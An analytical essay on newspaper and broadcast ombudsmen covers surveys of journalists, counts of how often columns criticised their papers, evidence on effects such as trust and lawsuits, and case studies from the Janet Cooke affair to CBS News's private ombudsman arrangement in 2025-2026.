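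Journalists also brought ombudsmen information. Chacón counted *Boston Globe* staff among his best sources, and Sullivan received anonymous calls from inside the *Times* building. Alexander was more wary, because the *Post* was a competitive place and a tip could be an attempt to damage a rival, though he found that most people who tipped him off cared about the paper. An ombudsman who relies on such tips has to protect the sources and check their motives. Chacón said he sometimes asked sources outright why a matter bothered them.

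An ombudsman can lose colleagues' support when those colleagues are replaced. Marty Baron, the *Globe*'s editor, had a stormy relationship with the previous ombudsman, so Chacón held long talks with Baron to avoid a repeat. Mark Prendergast had less success at *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the American military. He said his relationship with its two most senior editors was tense from the start and got worse, yet he stayed from 2009 to 2012. An ombudsman can evidently stay in the job without the editors' support, although the work is likely to be slower and lonelier.

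Canadian ombudsmen had similar experiences in the late 1980s. John Brown of the *Edmonton Journal* called the job "a very lonely occupation" and generally avoided socialising with newsroom staff. At the *Calgary Herald*, Jim Stott criticised columnists who then wrote to the publisher to demand that he be fired. Most Canadian ombudsmen answered only to the publisher, according to Delap, so angry colleagues could ask the publisher to remove an ombudsman but could not do it themselves.

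### What editors and journalists say

Kenneth Starck and Julie Eisele surveyed ombudsmen and their editors for *Newspaper Ombudsmanship as Viewed by Ombudsmen and their Editors* (1999). Both groups agreed that the post increased fairness and accuracy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the editors worked at papers that had chosen to have an ombudsman. Starck was also close to the subject, because he had been ombudsman of the *Cedar Rapids Gazette* in Iowa.

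Editors at papers without an ombudsman were more critical. Tom Fiedler of the *Miami Herald*, which dropped its reader representative in 2001, told Dorroh that the post easily became a crutch for journalists who should fix their own mistakes. Ellen Soeteber of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* thought that a reader's objection to a gruesome photograph had more force when the editor who chose the picture heard the complaint directly. Art Nauman, a former ombudsman of the *Sacramento Bee*, replied that an editor would be less willing than an ombudsman to criticise the staff in public, because their mistakes reflect on the editor. The two sides are discussing separate tasks. Editors can listen to readers as well as an ombudsman can, perhaps better, but they are badly placed to judge their own papers.

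The usual explanation for the small number of ombudsmen is money. Nemeth's 1999 survey put their average salary at between $75,000 and $100,000, enough that a publisher might consider hiring another reporter instead. Alex Jones, who directed a centre on the press at Harvard, thought the hundred largest American papers could afford an ombudsman but did not want one, because ombudsmen make people angry, especially inside the paper. Bill Keller, executive editor of the *New York Times*, gave this view some support in a 2003 memo about the paper's decades of resistance. He wrote that the *Times* had worried about nit-picking, staff morale, and other editors feeling less responsible for representing readers.

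Ordinary journalists seem to be friendlier to the post than this suggests, at least in Portugal. In the summer of 2001, Fidalgo sent questionnaires to all 457 full-time journalists at the three Portuguese dailies that had an ombudsman, and received 250 valid replies. About 98% of respondents approved of having an ombudsman at their paper, 78% thought the post useful or very useful, and 65% thought it effective.

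Their idea of effectiveness was modest. When Fidalgo asked what the ombudsman had achieved, 77% chose greater openness towards readers, and 67% chose more careful attention by journalists to their daily routines. Only 7% chose concrete changes in the newspaper. Among those who thought the ombudsman had little or no effect, the most common explanation was that the ombudsman had no real power to change anything.

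A sizeable minority also shared the sceptics' suspicions. When choosing up to three phrases that defined the role, about a quarter included "a public relations service", and 26% agreed with the criticism that ombudsmen lack independence because the newspaper employs them. These colleagues see an ombudsman's work up close, so their doubts deserve some weight.

Fidalgo's figures probably overstate newsroom support a little. Journalists in leading positions made up 16% of those who received the questionnaire but 23% of those who returned it, and they were more inclined to read the ombudsman's column and agree with it. Only 55% of journalists under 36 usually or often agreed with the ombudsman's judgments, compared with 80% of those aged 46 to 55. Ombudsmen had also been working at Portugal's newspapers for only about four years, and Fidalgo wonders whether the journalists' enthusiasm was a little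 naive.

### People the surveys miss

Ombudsmen tend to believe in the post. When a columnist in *Advertising Age* argued in 2008 that blogs had made them unnecessary, every ombudsman the magazine AJR spoke to rejected the idea. Seven of the eight in the 2020 interviews thought that bringing the post back would help restore trust in the press. Gold, the exception, thought a neutral person could help with accuracy but was not convinced that accuracy was related to credibility. The seven may be right, but people who spent years in a job are poor judges of whether the public needed it.

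People who wanted to be critical and never got the job are harder to find. A chief editor who does not want a critical readers' editor, like the two in the Dutch study, can choose a compliant candidate and never need to interfere. The compliant readers' editor could truthfully tell a researcher that nobody had ever changed a column.

Most surveys also leave out ombudsmen who left early, because they cover people currently in the post. Ben Bagdikian, one of the two journalists who proposed the post in 1967, became ombudsman of the *Washington Post* and resigned in 1972 after less than a year. Delap reports that Bagdikian had written about Black employees who believed the paper discriminated against them, and had suggested at a Harvard seminar that economic boycotts would make newspapers listen to the public. The *Post* refused to publish some of his more critical columns. The paper later gave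 outsiders two-year contracts similar to those Bagdikian had advised when he left, though he had wanted contracts that could not be cancelled or renewed.

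## Measured output and effects: what ombudsmen published and whether it changed anything

Anyone can check what ombudsmen say about themselves by counting how often their published columns found fault with the paper. Their effects are much harder to study, because a researcher would need to know how accurate or trusted the same paper would have been without an ombudsman, and almost nobody has been able to find out. As late as 2000, The Christian Science Monitor reported that research on the impact of ombudsmen was just starting.

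### What the columns concluded

Neil Nemeth and Craig Sanders were among the first to study the columns, in *Ombudsmen's Interactions with Public Through Columns* (1999). Judging by the title of their 2001 article, *Meaningful Discussion of Performance Missing*, they thought newspapers were not discussing their own work in much depth.

*Ombudsman and active readers* (Palau-Sampio, Gutiérrez-Lozano and Gómez-Mompart, 2016) gives a more recent count. It covers the first column of each month from nine newspapers in eight countries, from January 2014 to December 2015. Holidays and changes of ombudsman left gaps, so the sample has 197 of a possible 216 columns. The study sorts them by conclusion into five categories, which the table shows for each newspaper.

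| Paper | Columns | Openly criticised the paper | Admitted an error | Hoped for improvement | Left the question open | Defended the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 24 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| *El País* | 20 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| *La Vanguardia* | 18 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| *Público* | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| *Toronto Star* | 21 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| *Folha de S.Paulo* | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
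| *Guardian* | 24 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| *Le Monde* | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| *Tribune de Genève* | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 197 | 17 | 23 | 31 | 70 | 56 |

Only 9% of the columns openly criticised the paper, and another 12% admitted an error, while 28% defended the paper and 36% reached no verdict. About a fifth of the columns were therefore critical, or a little over a third if those hoping for improvement count as mildly critical.

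Palau-Sampio and colleagues predicted that ombudsmen would never openly criticise their newspapers on matters of substance. That looks too strong, since 17 columns were openly critical. Their broader conclusion, that ombudsmen behave like diplomats and are readier to justify a failure than to investigate it, fits most of the newspapers better. It fits the *New York Times* worst, since Margaret Sullivan criticised the paper or admitted an error in 13 of her 24 columns. The ombudsmen of *Le Monde* and the *Tribune de Genève* did neither in any of their 42 columns.

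The sample does not support the idea that a well-protected ombudsman will write harsh columns. Chris Elliott of the *Guardian* had some of the strongest written protections of any ombudsman, yet none of his columns in the sample openly criticised the paper. His office also published daily corrections, however, so he could put a mistake right without writing a column. *Folha*'s ombudsmen had job protection too, yet their columns were the most likely to defend the paper. Nine papers are far too few to show that protections don't matter, especially as most of them had only one ombudsman in the period.

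The researchers also recorded what the columns were about and whom the ombudsmen consulted. Content and editorial treatment, such as slanted election coverage, was the main subject of 63 columns, while 37 dealt with errors and formal matters and 36 with ethics. Only 13 dealt with a paper's sources, including its use of anonymous ones. The ombudsman consulted journalists and managers at the paper in 80 columns and outside experts in 15. Consulting the newsroom is sensible because the journalists responsible for a story usually know most about it, but it also means that the newsroom supplied most of the explanations.

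An ombudsman can write freely and still avoid trouble by choosing safe subjects. Daniel Cornu of the *Tribune de Genève* chose his own subject in 15 of his 24 columns, and some of his columns were about the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*. Columns about other publications do not hold his own employer to account.

Two weaknesses in the study could affect its totals. Palau-Sampio and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only the complaints ombudsmen chose to publish, so an ombudsman who ignored the most damaging complaints could look quite balanced. They also don't describe any test of whether a second person would have sorted the columns the same way, and the difference between admitting an error and hoping for improvement is not clear-cut.

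Counting columns also misses ombudsmen who don't write any. In 1984, more than a quarter of the American ombudsmen Tate counted wrote none. Glenn Drosendahl of the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* told Dorroh that he kept his criticism inside the paper because he thought the staff learned better without a "public bloodletting". He may have been right, but readers had no way to judge his work.

Broadcasters' findings can be hard to trace too. *Dealing with viewers' complaints* (Palau-Sampio, 2017) audited the websites of ten public broadcasters in Western Europe, checking among other things whether they explained their complaints process and published results. The BBC did best and Italy's RAI worst, and Palau-Sampio thought the broadcasters could be substantially more transparent. She had first sent a questionnaire to the people in charge of complaints, but only a few filled it in.

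### Mild columns and critical ones

A column that sides with the newspaper may be correct. In October 2015 Elliott agreed with a reader that the *Guardian* had got a date wrong, but rejected the complaint because the mistake was not a "significant" error under the newspaper's editorial code. Palau-Sampio and colleagues cite this as an explicit defence of the newspaper, but it could equally be a fair application of the code.

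Researchers can't tell whether an ombudsman is honest by counting verdicts for the newspaper unless they know how many complaints were justified. If 20 out of 100 complaints are justified, an ombudsman who judges every case correctly will side with the newspaper 80 times. One who is biased toward the newsroom and wrongly rejects half of the justified complaints will side with it 90 times. To find out how many were justified, someone independent would have to judge the same complaints again. Appeals to a press council could provide some of this evidence, although people who appeal are unlikely to be typical complainants.

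Columns could also become milder because the ombudsman is succeeding. Arthur Nauman of the *Sacramento Bee* believed journalists worked more carefully when they knew the ombudsman might scold them in print. If he was right, a good ombudsman should gradually find less to criticise.

A harsh column is good evidence that the ombudsman was free to publish it, but much weaker evidence that anyone acted on it. In 2013 NPR's ombudsman published a 35,000-word report concluding that the network should not have aired a celebrated investigative series. NPR admitted a lack of nuance and some poor citation of sources but disputed the report's main conclusion, according to Poynter (2013). Managers can also ignore an ombudsman. In Fidalgo's survey of Portuguese journalists, 39% of those who thought their ombudsman had little or no effect said one reason was that executives ignored the recommendations.

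A count of critical columns also gives the same weight to small and large failings, and would reveal very little about how deeply an ombudsman examined a complaint. The public editor of the *Toronto Star* criticised her paper for a racial stereotype and for errors in its crosswords. Her predecessor Borden Spears, ombudsman in the 1970s, was admired for finding the larger problem behind individual complaints. When one reader accused the *Star* of favouring white people in its foreign coverage and another accused it of favouring Black fighters in Rhodesia, he concluded that both felt cheated by the paper. The Ryerson Review of Journalism, a Canadian magazine, lamented that none of the country's six later newspaper ombudsmen had renewed a serious debate about the credibility of the press.

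### Effects on journalists

David Pritchard came closest to testing whether ombudsmen change newsrooms. His 1993 study compared the opinions of journalists at newspapers with and without an ombudsman. Fidalgo reports that Pritchard found no substantial difference in their opinions on controversial matters such as newsgathering techniques, but that journalists at papers with an ombudsman had a more positive view of their own paper's performance.

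The null result counts against a large effect on journalists' ethical views, but it doesn't rule out an effect on how carefully they work. A reporter could approve of the same newsgathering methods as before and still check names more thoroughly, which a survey of opinions would not detect. As for the positive result, papers with an ombudsman may have been better, or their journalists may have taken the ombudsman's presence as proof that they were, even if the work had not improved.

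Earlier studies had suggested that journalists work more carefully when their newspaper has an ombudsman. Pritchard offered two explanations: newspapers that appoint one may already have a culture that encourages careful work, or journalists may fear public criticism and a negative note in their personnel files. Only the second would be an effect of the ombudsman. Fidalgo prefers the first. He thinks newspapers mostly appoint an ombudsman because they already care about ethics, and that the ombudsman then helps sustain that concern. In his survey, 48% of respondents credited the ombudsman with more internal debate, and far fewer with concrete changes to the newspaper. This fits his view reasonably well, but the survey included no newspapers without an ombudsman for comparison.

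Moses collected several examples of ombudsmen bringing about concrete changes. The most convincing is from the *Florida Times-Union* in Jacksonville, which printed the address of a murdered man while his killer was still at large. His widow, who had a baby, called the paper because she was frightened. Mike Clark, the paper's reader advocate, urged changes, and the paper added a section on crime victims to its ethics policy and trained its staff on it. An editor might have done the same after such a call, but Clark doubted that anyone else would have had the time.

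Other examples are weaker. Joann Byrd, ombudsman of the *Washington Post* from 1992 to 1995, wrote that Black people appeared too rarely in the paper's feature photographs, and then saw them appear more often. The executive editor agreed that she had made a difference, which is useful confirmation from someone she was criticising, but Moses gives no count of the photographs. Alex Jones, who had worked as a reporter at the *New York Times*, told Dorroh that the paper introduced a three-tier system of corrections in direct response to its public editor's columns. But the *Times* was also recovering from its fabrication scandal, which gave it other reasons to improve its corrections.

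The *Miami Herald*'s reader representative, Barbara Gutierrez, believed she had prevented an outcry by reminding editors of the Pearl Harbor anniversary. The *Herald* marked the date and received no complaints, while the *Washington Post* gave it little space and drew complaints. The comparison is weak evidence for the value of ombudsmen, because the *Post* had one too.

### Trust, cancellations and lawsuits

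The evidence on whether ombudsmen increased readers' trust is thin. Zagoria (1986), then ombudsman of the *Washington Post*, cited an American Society of Newspaper Editors study in which readers gave more credibility to papers with ombudsmen. That is a correlation, and papers with good reputations may have been more willing to appoint one. Bailey (2013, reprinting a 1990 article), who was the editor of three ombudsmen in Minneapolis over ten years, had the impression that they had reduced public hostility. He also warned against expecting miracles from one person at a paper that the public saw as part of the establishment.

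Counts of complaints and corrections would not settle whether ombudsmen improved the journalism. An ombudsman makes complaining easier, so complaints may rise even while the journalism improves. Corrections may also rise, because somebody is now looking for errors. A fall in either count could mean that the paper is making fewer mistakes, or that readers have stopped bothering to complain.

Cancelled subscriptions look like a better measure, since readers who cancel give up something they paid for. Narda Zacchino became the *Los Angeles Times*'s first reader representative in March 1999. In the last nine months of that year, 23 subscribers cancelled for editorial reasons, compared with 444 in the same months of 1998. The Monitor's figures of 526 and 43 cover the full years ending in March 1999 and March 2000. If both sets of figures come from the same records, the paper had 20 such cancellations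 in the first three months of 2000, nearly as many as in the previous nine but well below the 82 in the same months of 1999.

A fall of 95% within nine months is suspiciously large for one small office. Zacchino's explanation was that angry subscribers could now call her office instead of the subscription department, and were sometimes satisfied. Some of those calls probably saved a subscription, but others may only have changed the reason the paper recorded for a cancellation. Comparing the paper's total cancellations with those at a similar paper without a reader representative would help to distinguish the two effects.

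The claim that ombudsmen reduce lawsuits has a clearer mechanism. *Ombudsmen and the bottom line* (Glaser, 1995) draws on the Iowa Libel Research Project, which studied 164 libel filings. The researchers found that people who sued had typically complained to the news organisation first. They usually reached the story's writer or editor, who was defensive, and came away angrier. Gilbert Cranberg, one of the researchers, recommended putting some distance between the complainant and the people responsible for the story, which an ombudsman does.

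But the project did not test whether ombudsmen prevent lawsuits. It started with people who had sued, so it could not show how many others got the same defensive response and did not sue. Gary Pruitt, a media lawyer who ran the company that owned Glaser's paper, also thought the results were somewhat skewed, because few people will admit that they sued out of greed or spite. He still agreed that respectful treatment keeps many complaints out of court.

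Glaser, who was the ombudsman of the *Fresno Bee* and president of the profession's association, admitted she could not prove the economic case for ombudsmen. Her best estimate came from Richard Cunningham, who thought he had prevented two to six lawsuits in eight years at the *Minneapolis Tribune*. Pruitt put the average cost of defending a suit at well over $100,000. At exactly $100,000 each, Cunningham would have saved his paper $25,000 to $75,000 a year. The most common salary bracket in a 1993 survey of ombudsmen was $50,000 to $62,499, so the savings would have covered such a salary only towards the top of his range. Glaser was willing to bet that she prevented at least one suit a year, which would more than cover it. Both estimates depend on ombudsmen guessing which callers would otherwise have sued.

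### Which papers appoint an ombudsman

Any comparison between papers with and without an ombudsman has a selection problem. Around 2000, only about 35 of the 1,489 American dailies, or about 2.4%, had an ombudsman. These papers chose to appoint one, and they may have differed from the rest before they did.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 149 of the 1,489 papers are unusually careful and make 2 errors per 100 articles, while the others make 4. Suppose also that 28 of the 35 ombudsmen work at careful papers and that no ombudsman has any effect on errors. Papers with an ombudsman would then average 2.4 errors per 100 articles, and papers without one about 3.8. A researcher comparing the two groups would find 37% fewer errors at papers with an ombudsman, even though the ombudsmen had prevented no errors.

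Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because some papers appoint an ombudsman when they are in trouble. The *Miami Herald* was losing circulation when it created the post, and the *New York Times* had just been through its fabrication scandal. *The loneliest job in the newsroom* (McKenna, 2014, reprinted from 1993) describes how readers of the *Amarillo Globe-News* in Texas launched a boycott of subscriptions and advertising in late 1987 over "negative" coverage, including reports of cost overruns at a university president's mansion. The paper later appointed an ombudsman. Comparing papers like these with papers that were not in trouble would make ombudsmen look ineffective or even harmful.

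Comparing a troubled paper with its own past has the opposite fault, because it can overstate the ombudsman's effect. If a paper normally gets 300 angry letters a month, receives 500 during a boycott and then appoints an ombudsman, the number will probably fall once the boycott ends. A return to 300 would be a 40% drop, even if the ombudsman had no effect.

Nobody appears to have avoided these problems by randomly assigning ombudsmen to newspapers, and few publishers would agree to it. The real effect may also be small. Claude-Jean Bertrand, a scholar of media accountability whom Palau-Sampio quotes, thought ombudsmen, press councils and ethics codes were useful but wrote that "None can be expected to produce great direct effects." If an ombudsman reduced errors by 5%, a researcher would struggle to detect the reduction among 35 papers whose error rates could differ from those of other papers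 by much more for other reasons.

Closures made to save money might provide better evidence, because they depend less on how readers felt about the paper. The *Press-Enterprise* in Riverside, California, abolished its ombudsman's post in 1999 to free money for reporters. Comparing how its error count changed after the closure with the change at similar papers that never had an ombudsman would control for many of the lasting differences between papers. The comparison would still not fully isolate the ombudsman's effect, since any reporters hired with the savings could also change the number of errors.

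## Case reports: ombudsmen during newsroom scandals

Most ombudsmen's columns deal with routine complaints, so averages are little help in understanding what happens when the employer is in serious trouble. Ombudsmen at two American newspapers published their own accounts of such trouble in 1981, 2004 and 2006. The CBS News ombudsman has published nothing, so the record there comes from other people. In a Dutch case, unlike the American ones, there was a body that could punish the broadcaster at fault.

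### Janet Cooke's invented addict

On 28 September 1980 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story, "Jimmy's World", about an eight-year-old heroin addict. The police searched the city for 17 days without finding him. In April 1981 the story won a Pulitzer Prize, and within two days its author, Janet Cooke, admitted that she had made the boy up and resigned. On Sunday 19 April the *Post* published a long investigation by its ombudsman, Bill Green.

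Bill Green, the *Washington Post* ombudsman who investigated Janet Cooke's fabricated story, was on loan from Duke University's administration and due back in August. According to the *Post*'s *Bill Green, Post ombudsman who investigated fabricated Janet Cooke story*, he recalled that the paper had "put no constraints" on the job. In *THE PLAYERS* (1981), his report on the affair, Green explains that Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, had invited him to write it. Green thought an order would have violated the autonomy the *Post* had given its ombudsmen for over a decade. Twenty reporters objected to a one-man inquiry and wanted the newsroom to cover the story, but he turned them down. Four employees he had requested helped him, and the one who edited the text changed nothing without his approval.

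Green had close to complete access. Bradlee and the publisher, Donald Graham, told the staff to give "full disclosure", and Green got an answer to every question about how the paper had handled the story. But one editor kept his off-the-record talks with Cooke private, and Cooke herself refused to see Green.

Green found that many people had doubted the story but that their doubts had not reached the top editors. Milton Coleman, who edited it, never asked Cooke for the mother's name or address. He relied on the editors above him to catch anything he missed, and he later thought they had assumed he knew who the boy was. Courtland Milloy, a reporter, drove with Cooke through the neighbourhood where the boy supposedly lived and saw that she did not know the area. He told Coleman, who attributed Milloy's doubts partly to jealousy. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, Cooke's first editor at the paper, also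 told Coleman that she did not believe the story. Another reporter said that about two dozen people had discussed their doubts but had not gone to the top editors, because they had no proof. Bradlee said nobody had ever told him about the doubts.

The report blamed Bradlee and his deputy by name, along with Coleman and the metropolitan editor, Bob Woodward, and called the affair "a complete systems failure". Two of its 15 conclusions were that the paper should check every applicant's credentials and that it should not run a story if the reporter will not name the anonymous source to an editor.

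This is strong evidence of independence in practice, since a visiting administrator blamed the executive editor in the executive editor's own newspaper. But the *Post* also had little left to hide, because Cooke had confessed and the *Wall Street Journal* had printed its own account two days earlier. Green was also gentler on the institution than on the individuals. He wrote that the system failed because nobody used it, not because it was faulty, and that it would be "overreaching" to doubt any other story in the paper. Green describes no check of the 52 stories Cooke had published before "Jimmy's World", and four days' work could not support so broad a reassurance.

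Green also got involved late. He was already ombudsman when the story ran, but the exposure began with the *Toledo Blade*, Cooke's former paper, whose editors noticed that her official biography did not match what they knew about her. His report does not mention any of the doubters coming to him, or what he did about the story while the police were searching. A confidential way to reach him might have helped, because a reporter with a suspicion and no proof could not demand Cooke's notes, while an ombudsman could at least have asked for them.

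The report contains more promises than reforms. Graham said the paper should work out what changes to make and then make them. Bradlee said that after five days he was not sure how to stop another reporter from betraying the paper's trust.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Daniel Okrent, the first public editor of the *New York Times*, also investigated a failure that others had already noticed. From September 2002 to June 2003, the paper had published many stories suggesting that Saddam Hussein had, or was acquiring, weapons of mass destruction. Okrent started in December 2003, when the weapons had still not been found. He had agreed with the executive editor, Bill Keller, to leave on 29 May 2005. Peterson's *Preserving Our Readers Trust* quotes his explanation that readers could have doubted his independence if he had been "running for re-election".

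At first Okrent refused to write about anything printed before he arrived. In March 2004 Keller wrote to him that he saw no "prima facie case for recanting or repudiating" the weapons stories, as AlterNet's *The New York Times Mea Culpa* (2004) reported. Early in May Okrent decided that his job included what the paper had failed to publish, which let him ask why it had never reexamined its coverage. On 18 May he told Keller that he would write about this, and Keller answered that an internal examination was already under way. On 26 May the editors published a note admitting serious faults, and Okrent's column followed four days later.

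The dates make it uncertain whether Okrent deserves credit for the editors' note. Keller said the paper had been planning it since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Times' latest misstep is also greatest*. If he was right, the conversation on 18 May did not start the review, though it may well have given the editors a deadline. Okrent's exchange with Keller in March could have contributed, but so could the many outside critics.

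The editors' note had blamed editors at several levels who were perhaps too intent on scoops. Okrent thought this mostly right but wanted to know which newsroom practices had led to the failure. For his New York Times column *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2004), he spoke to nearly two dozen current and former staff members who had worked on the coverage. He concluded that a "dysfunctional system" had let some reporters in Washington and Baghdad work outside the usual lines of supervision, and that editors had not listened to some colleagues who raised substantive questions. Howell Raines, the executive editor at the time, denied that the paper had abandoned its standard procedures.

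Okrent supported the argument with details that embarrassed the paper. Editors had waited a week to publish an article about pressure on CIA analysts, so it ran after the war had begun, deep inside the paper. The *Times* had also employed a niece of Ahmad Chalabi, an Iraqi exile and a source for its reporters, in its Kuwait bureau for several months without telling readers.

Critics had concentrated on one reporter, Judith Miller. Okrent thought it inaccurate and unfair to blame her alone for the failure. He noted that editors had run a headline about radioactive material on a Miller story that said the find was very unlikely to be related to weapons. He wrote, "The failure was not individual, but institutional." His column is a good counterexample to Theodore Glasser's earlier complaint that ombudsmen criticise individual errors but leave a newsroom's values alone.

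Columbia Journalism Review's *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (2004) called the column "belated but scathing", which seems fair. It appeared 14 months after the invasion, although the *Times* had no public editor for the first nine of those months. Okrent complained that the editors had put their own note on page A10, the kind of place where they had buried the sceptical stories. He wanted the paper to investigate how its sources had used it. The editors' note had promised more reporting to set the record straight, but the editors would decide how far that reporting examined their own conduct.

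### Twenty-eight unanswered questions

Okrent's successor, Byron Calame, got far less help from the same executive editor. In December 2005 the *Times* revealed that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping inside the United States without court warrants. Deep in the story, the paper disclosed in one sentence that it had delayed publication for a year after meeting government officials. The presidential election had been about 13 months earlier, in November 2004, so readers wanted to know whether the *Times* was already holding the story back when people voted.

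On 19 December Calame emailed 28 questions to Keller, who promptly declined to answer them. He then sent the same questions to the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, who also declined. Calame published a column about this on 1 January 2006. *I'm With Byron* (2006), a post on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes his judgment that the paper's explanation was "woefully inadequate". Calame wrote that the two men had urged everyone else to stay silent, so he decided not to question other editors and reporters, who would probably have given him mostly anonymous comments.

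Calame also told readers that this was the first time Keller and Sulzberger had refused such a request from him. Editor & Publisher's *NYT editor criticizes NSA story delay* adds that he thought a wish to protect sources might explain their silence. That would have been a good reason to refuse some of the questions, but it is hard to see how it could justify refusing all 28.

Calame kept asking, and in a follow-up column in August 2006, which Daily Kos quotes, he reported that Keller had now told him the *Times* had delayed drafts of the article before the 2004 election. Calame had worried that the paper's wording misled readers into thinking the delay came entirely after the vote. Anonymous sources had already told two other publications about the earlier drafts, but Calame got the executive editor to confirm the fact on the record.

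Salon's *What the Times knew, and when it knew it* (2006) reports that Salon asked the paper's spokeswoman the same question in December, whether the *Times* had known about the eavesdropping before the election, and never got an answer. Calame's position inside the paper may have helped him get one, though Keller may also have decided that the fact was no longer worth withholding once it had leaked.

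The case shows the value of a right to publish. Calame could not compel an answer, and nobody at the paper ranked above the publisher, who had refused him. If his job had been to report privately to the paper's leaders, he could only have reported the refusal to the people responsible for it. Because he had a column, readers learned that the paper's leaders would not explain themselves, though they still waited nearly eight months after the first questions for the most important answer.

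### Private reports at CBS News

The CBS News post comes from an agreement made in July 2025, when Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison, needed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve its purchase of Paramount. When it approved the $8 billion deal, the FCC (2025) announced that Skydance would have an ombudsman for at least two years. The ombudsman would report to the new company's president and evaluate complaints of bias. Brendan Carr, the commission's chairman, argued that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that the company's commitments would begin to regain their trust.

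Before the promise, Donald Trump had sued over the network's editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, his election opponent, and Carr had been investigating a complaint about the same interview. Paramount settled the lawsuit for $16 million three weeks before the approval.

Kenneth Weinstein, whom Paramount appointed that September, had no experience overseeing news coverage. He had worked with Jeff Shell, who would become the company's president, at the federal agency that oversees Voice of America. According to a *New York Times* report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in June 2026, viewers can send Weinstein complaints through a website, and when he flags a problem, Paramount's executives decide whether to raise it with CBS News. Two people said Weinstein had told employees that he was scheduled to work one day a month, though one added that he answered queries on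 other days.

In his first nine months, Weinstein made no public statement about the network's journalism, though he had plenty of possible subjects. Three employees said he had sent no staff-wide guidance either.

One was an interview with Trump that *60 Minutes* broadcast on 2 November 2025. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, sent Weinstein a formal complaint (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2025). He objected that CBS had cut a passage in which Trump said he would rather not be asked about a pardon, and another in which Trump told the interviewer she didn't have to air his remarks about the settlement. Raskin asked for the standards Weinstein applied, his assessment of the cuts and the internal documents.

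The letter is openly partisan and does not prove that CBS made the cuts to please Trump. CBS had posted the full transcript on its website, which suggests it was not trying to hide the cuts. But an ombudsman could have compared the transcript with the broadcast and ruled on each cut. Paramount's general counsel replied instead of Weinstein and said CBS had edited the interview for length, so Raskin got the company's defence but no independent finding.

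In December the network delayed a *60 Minutes* report by Sharyn Alfonsi a few hours before it was due to air. Alfonsi accused Bari Weiss, the editor-in-chief whom Ellison had installed, of meddling for political reasons. Alfonsi writes in *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark* (September 2026) that Weinstein never called her, before or after she spoke out. She is an interested party, since CBS did not renew her contract, and she does not say that she complained to Weinstein. Still, the dispute was widely reported, and an ombudsman who wanted to look into it would have known to call her.

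By June 2026 Weiss had fired three *60 Minutes* correspondents who complained of editorial interference. CBS News denied any interference. When the CNN anchor Jake Tapper asked Carr whether Weinstein should investigate the complaints, Carr replied, "I don't think so."

Paramount said in its defence that Weinstein had been doing the job as the company had always described it. It said he had independently assessed the issues brought to him and discussed them with the leadership "when appropriate". The company's commitment to the FCC supports this defence. It required an ombudsman who would report to the company's president, and did not mention reports to the public. Weinstein could have fulfilled it without publishing anything, and he may have given the executives frank advice.

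Jeffrey Dvorkin, who wrote the ombudsmen's handbook, thought an ombudsman who publishes nothing misses the purpose of the post. "What's the point then?" he asked, and wondered how Weinstein could convey the public's concerns. His criticism applies more to Paramount and the FCC than to Weinstein, because they set the terms. The FCC had presented the post as a way to promote transparency, but private reports cannot do that for viewers.

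### A second oversight body for CBS News

In September 2026 Paramount made a similar promise to twelve state attorneys general, who had sued to stop it from buying Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. To settle the case, Paramount agreed to create a five-person board to protect CBS News and CNN from influence by their owners and shareholders. Katz (2026), in *Can Paramount's CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?*, reports that Paramount's own directors will choose all five members. Funds tied to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi were due to put $24 billion into the deal, so the board may have to protect journalists from powerful investors.

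William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, had wanted Paramount to sell CNN, and told Columbia Journalism Review (*Done and dusted*) that he did not like how the company was running CBS News. Paramount's takeover closed on 6 October without that sale, according to Associated Press' *CNN now has a new owner* (2026). Paramount's David Ellison insisted that CNN would remain independent, The A.V. Club reported in *Ellison insists CNN will remain independent, just like CBS*.

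Alfonsi considers the board too weak because it cannot overrule an editorial decision and reports to Paramount's chief compliance officer. She would give it binding authority over personnel decisions, a chair with no ties to Ellison, and a duty to report publicly. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN "independence board" is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* warns that officials may be unable to enforce the agreement without interfering in the news themselves.

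The second objection is harder to answer, and it also applies to the ombudsman. A regulator that can demand that a newsroom appoint an ombudsman for bias can also use the post to pressure the newsroom. A duty to publish findings would at least let outsiders see whether this was happening, but it would not remove the pressure, since an ombudsman could publish exactly the criticism the regulator wanted.

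### Ongehoord Nederland

In Dutch public broadcasting, management can also use an ombudsman's findings as grounds for a penalty. Separate broadcasting associations make the programmes under an umbrella organisation, NPO, whose ombudsman judges them all by one journalistic code. Ongehoord Nederland ("Unheard Netherlands"), a right-wing association, joined the system in 2022. That year, after viewers complained, the ombudsman, Margo Smit, published a report finding that the association had repeatedly broken the code, in part by letting inaccurate claims stand. She could not punish the association, but NPO's management could, and fined it in response. In 2023 NPO asked the government to withdraw the association's licence, and the government declined.

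The ombudsman remained an adviser throughout, and other people decided on each penalty. This arrangement gives findings more force than a column that editors can ignore, and the investigator does not also have to choose the punishment. But journalists who expect a finding to lead to a fine have a reason to be less candid with the ombudsman.

The case was also easier for NPO than the Cooke affair was for the *Post*. NPO's managers were punishing a new and controversial member association. That they readily acted on these findings is weak evidence of what they would do with a finding against themselves.

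### The terms of office compared

The clearest difference between these cases is whether the ombudsman had the right to publish. Green, Okrent, Calame and Smit all had it, and outsiders know what each of them found. Weinstein had no public outlet, and after nine months outsiders knew of no findings from him.

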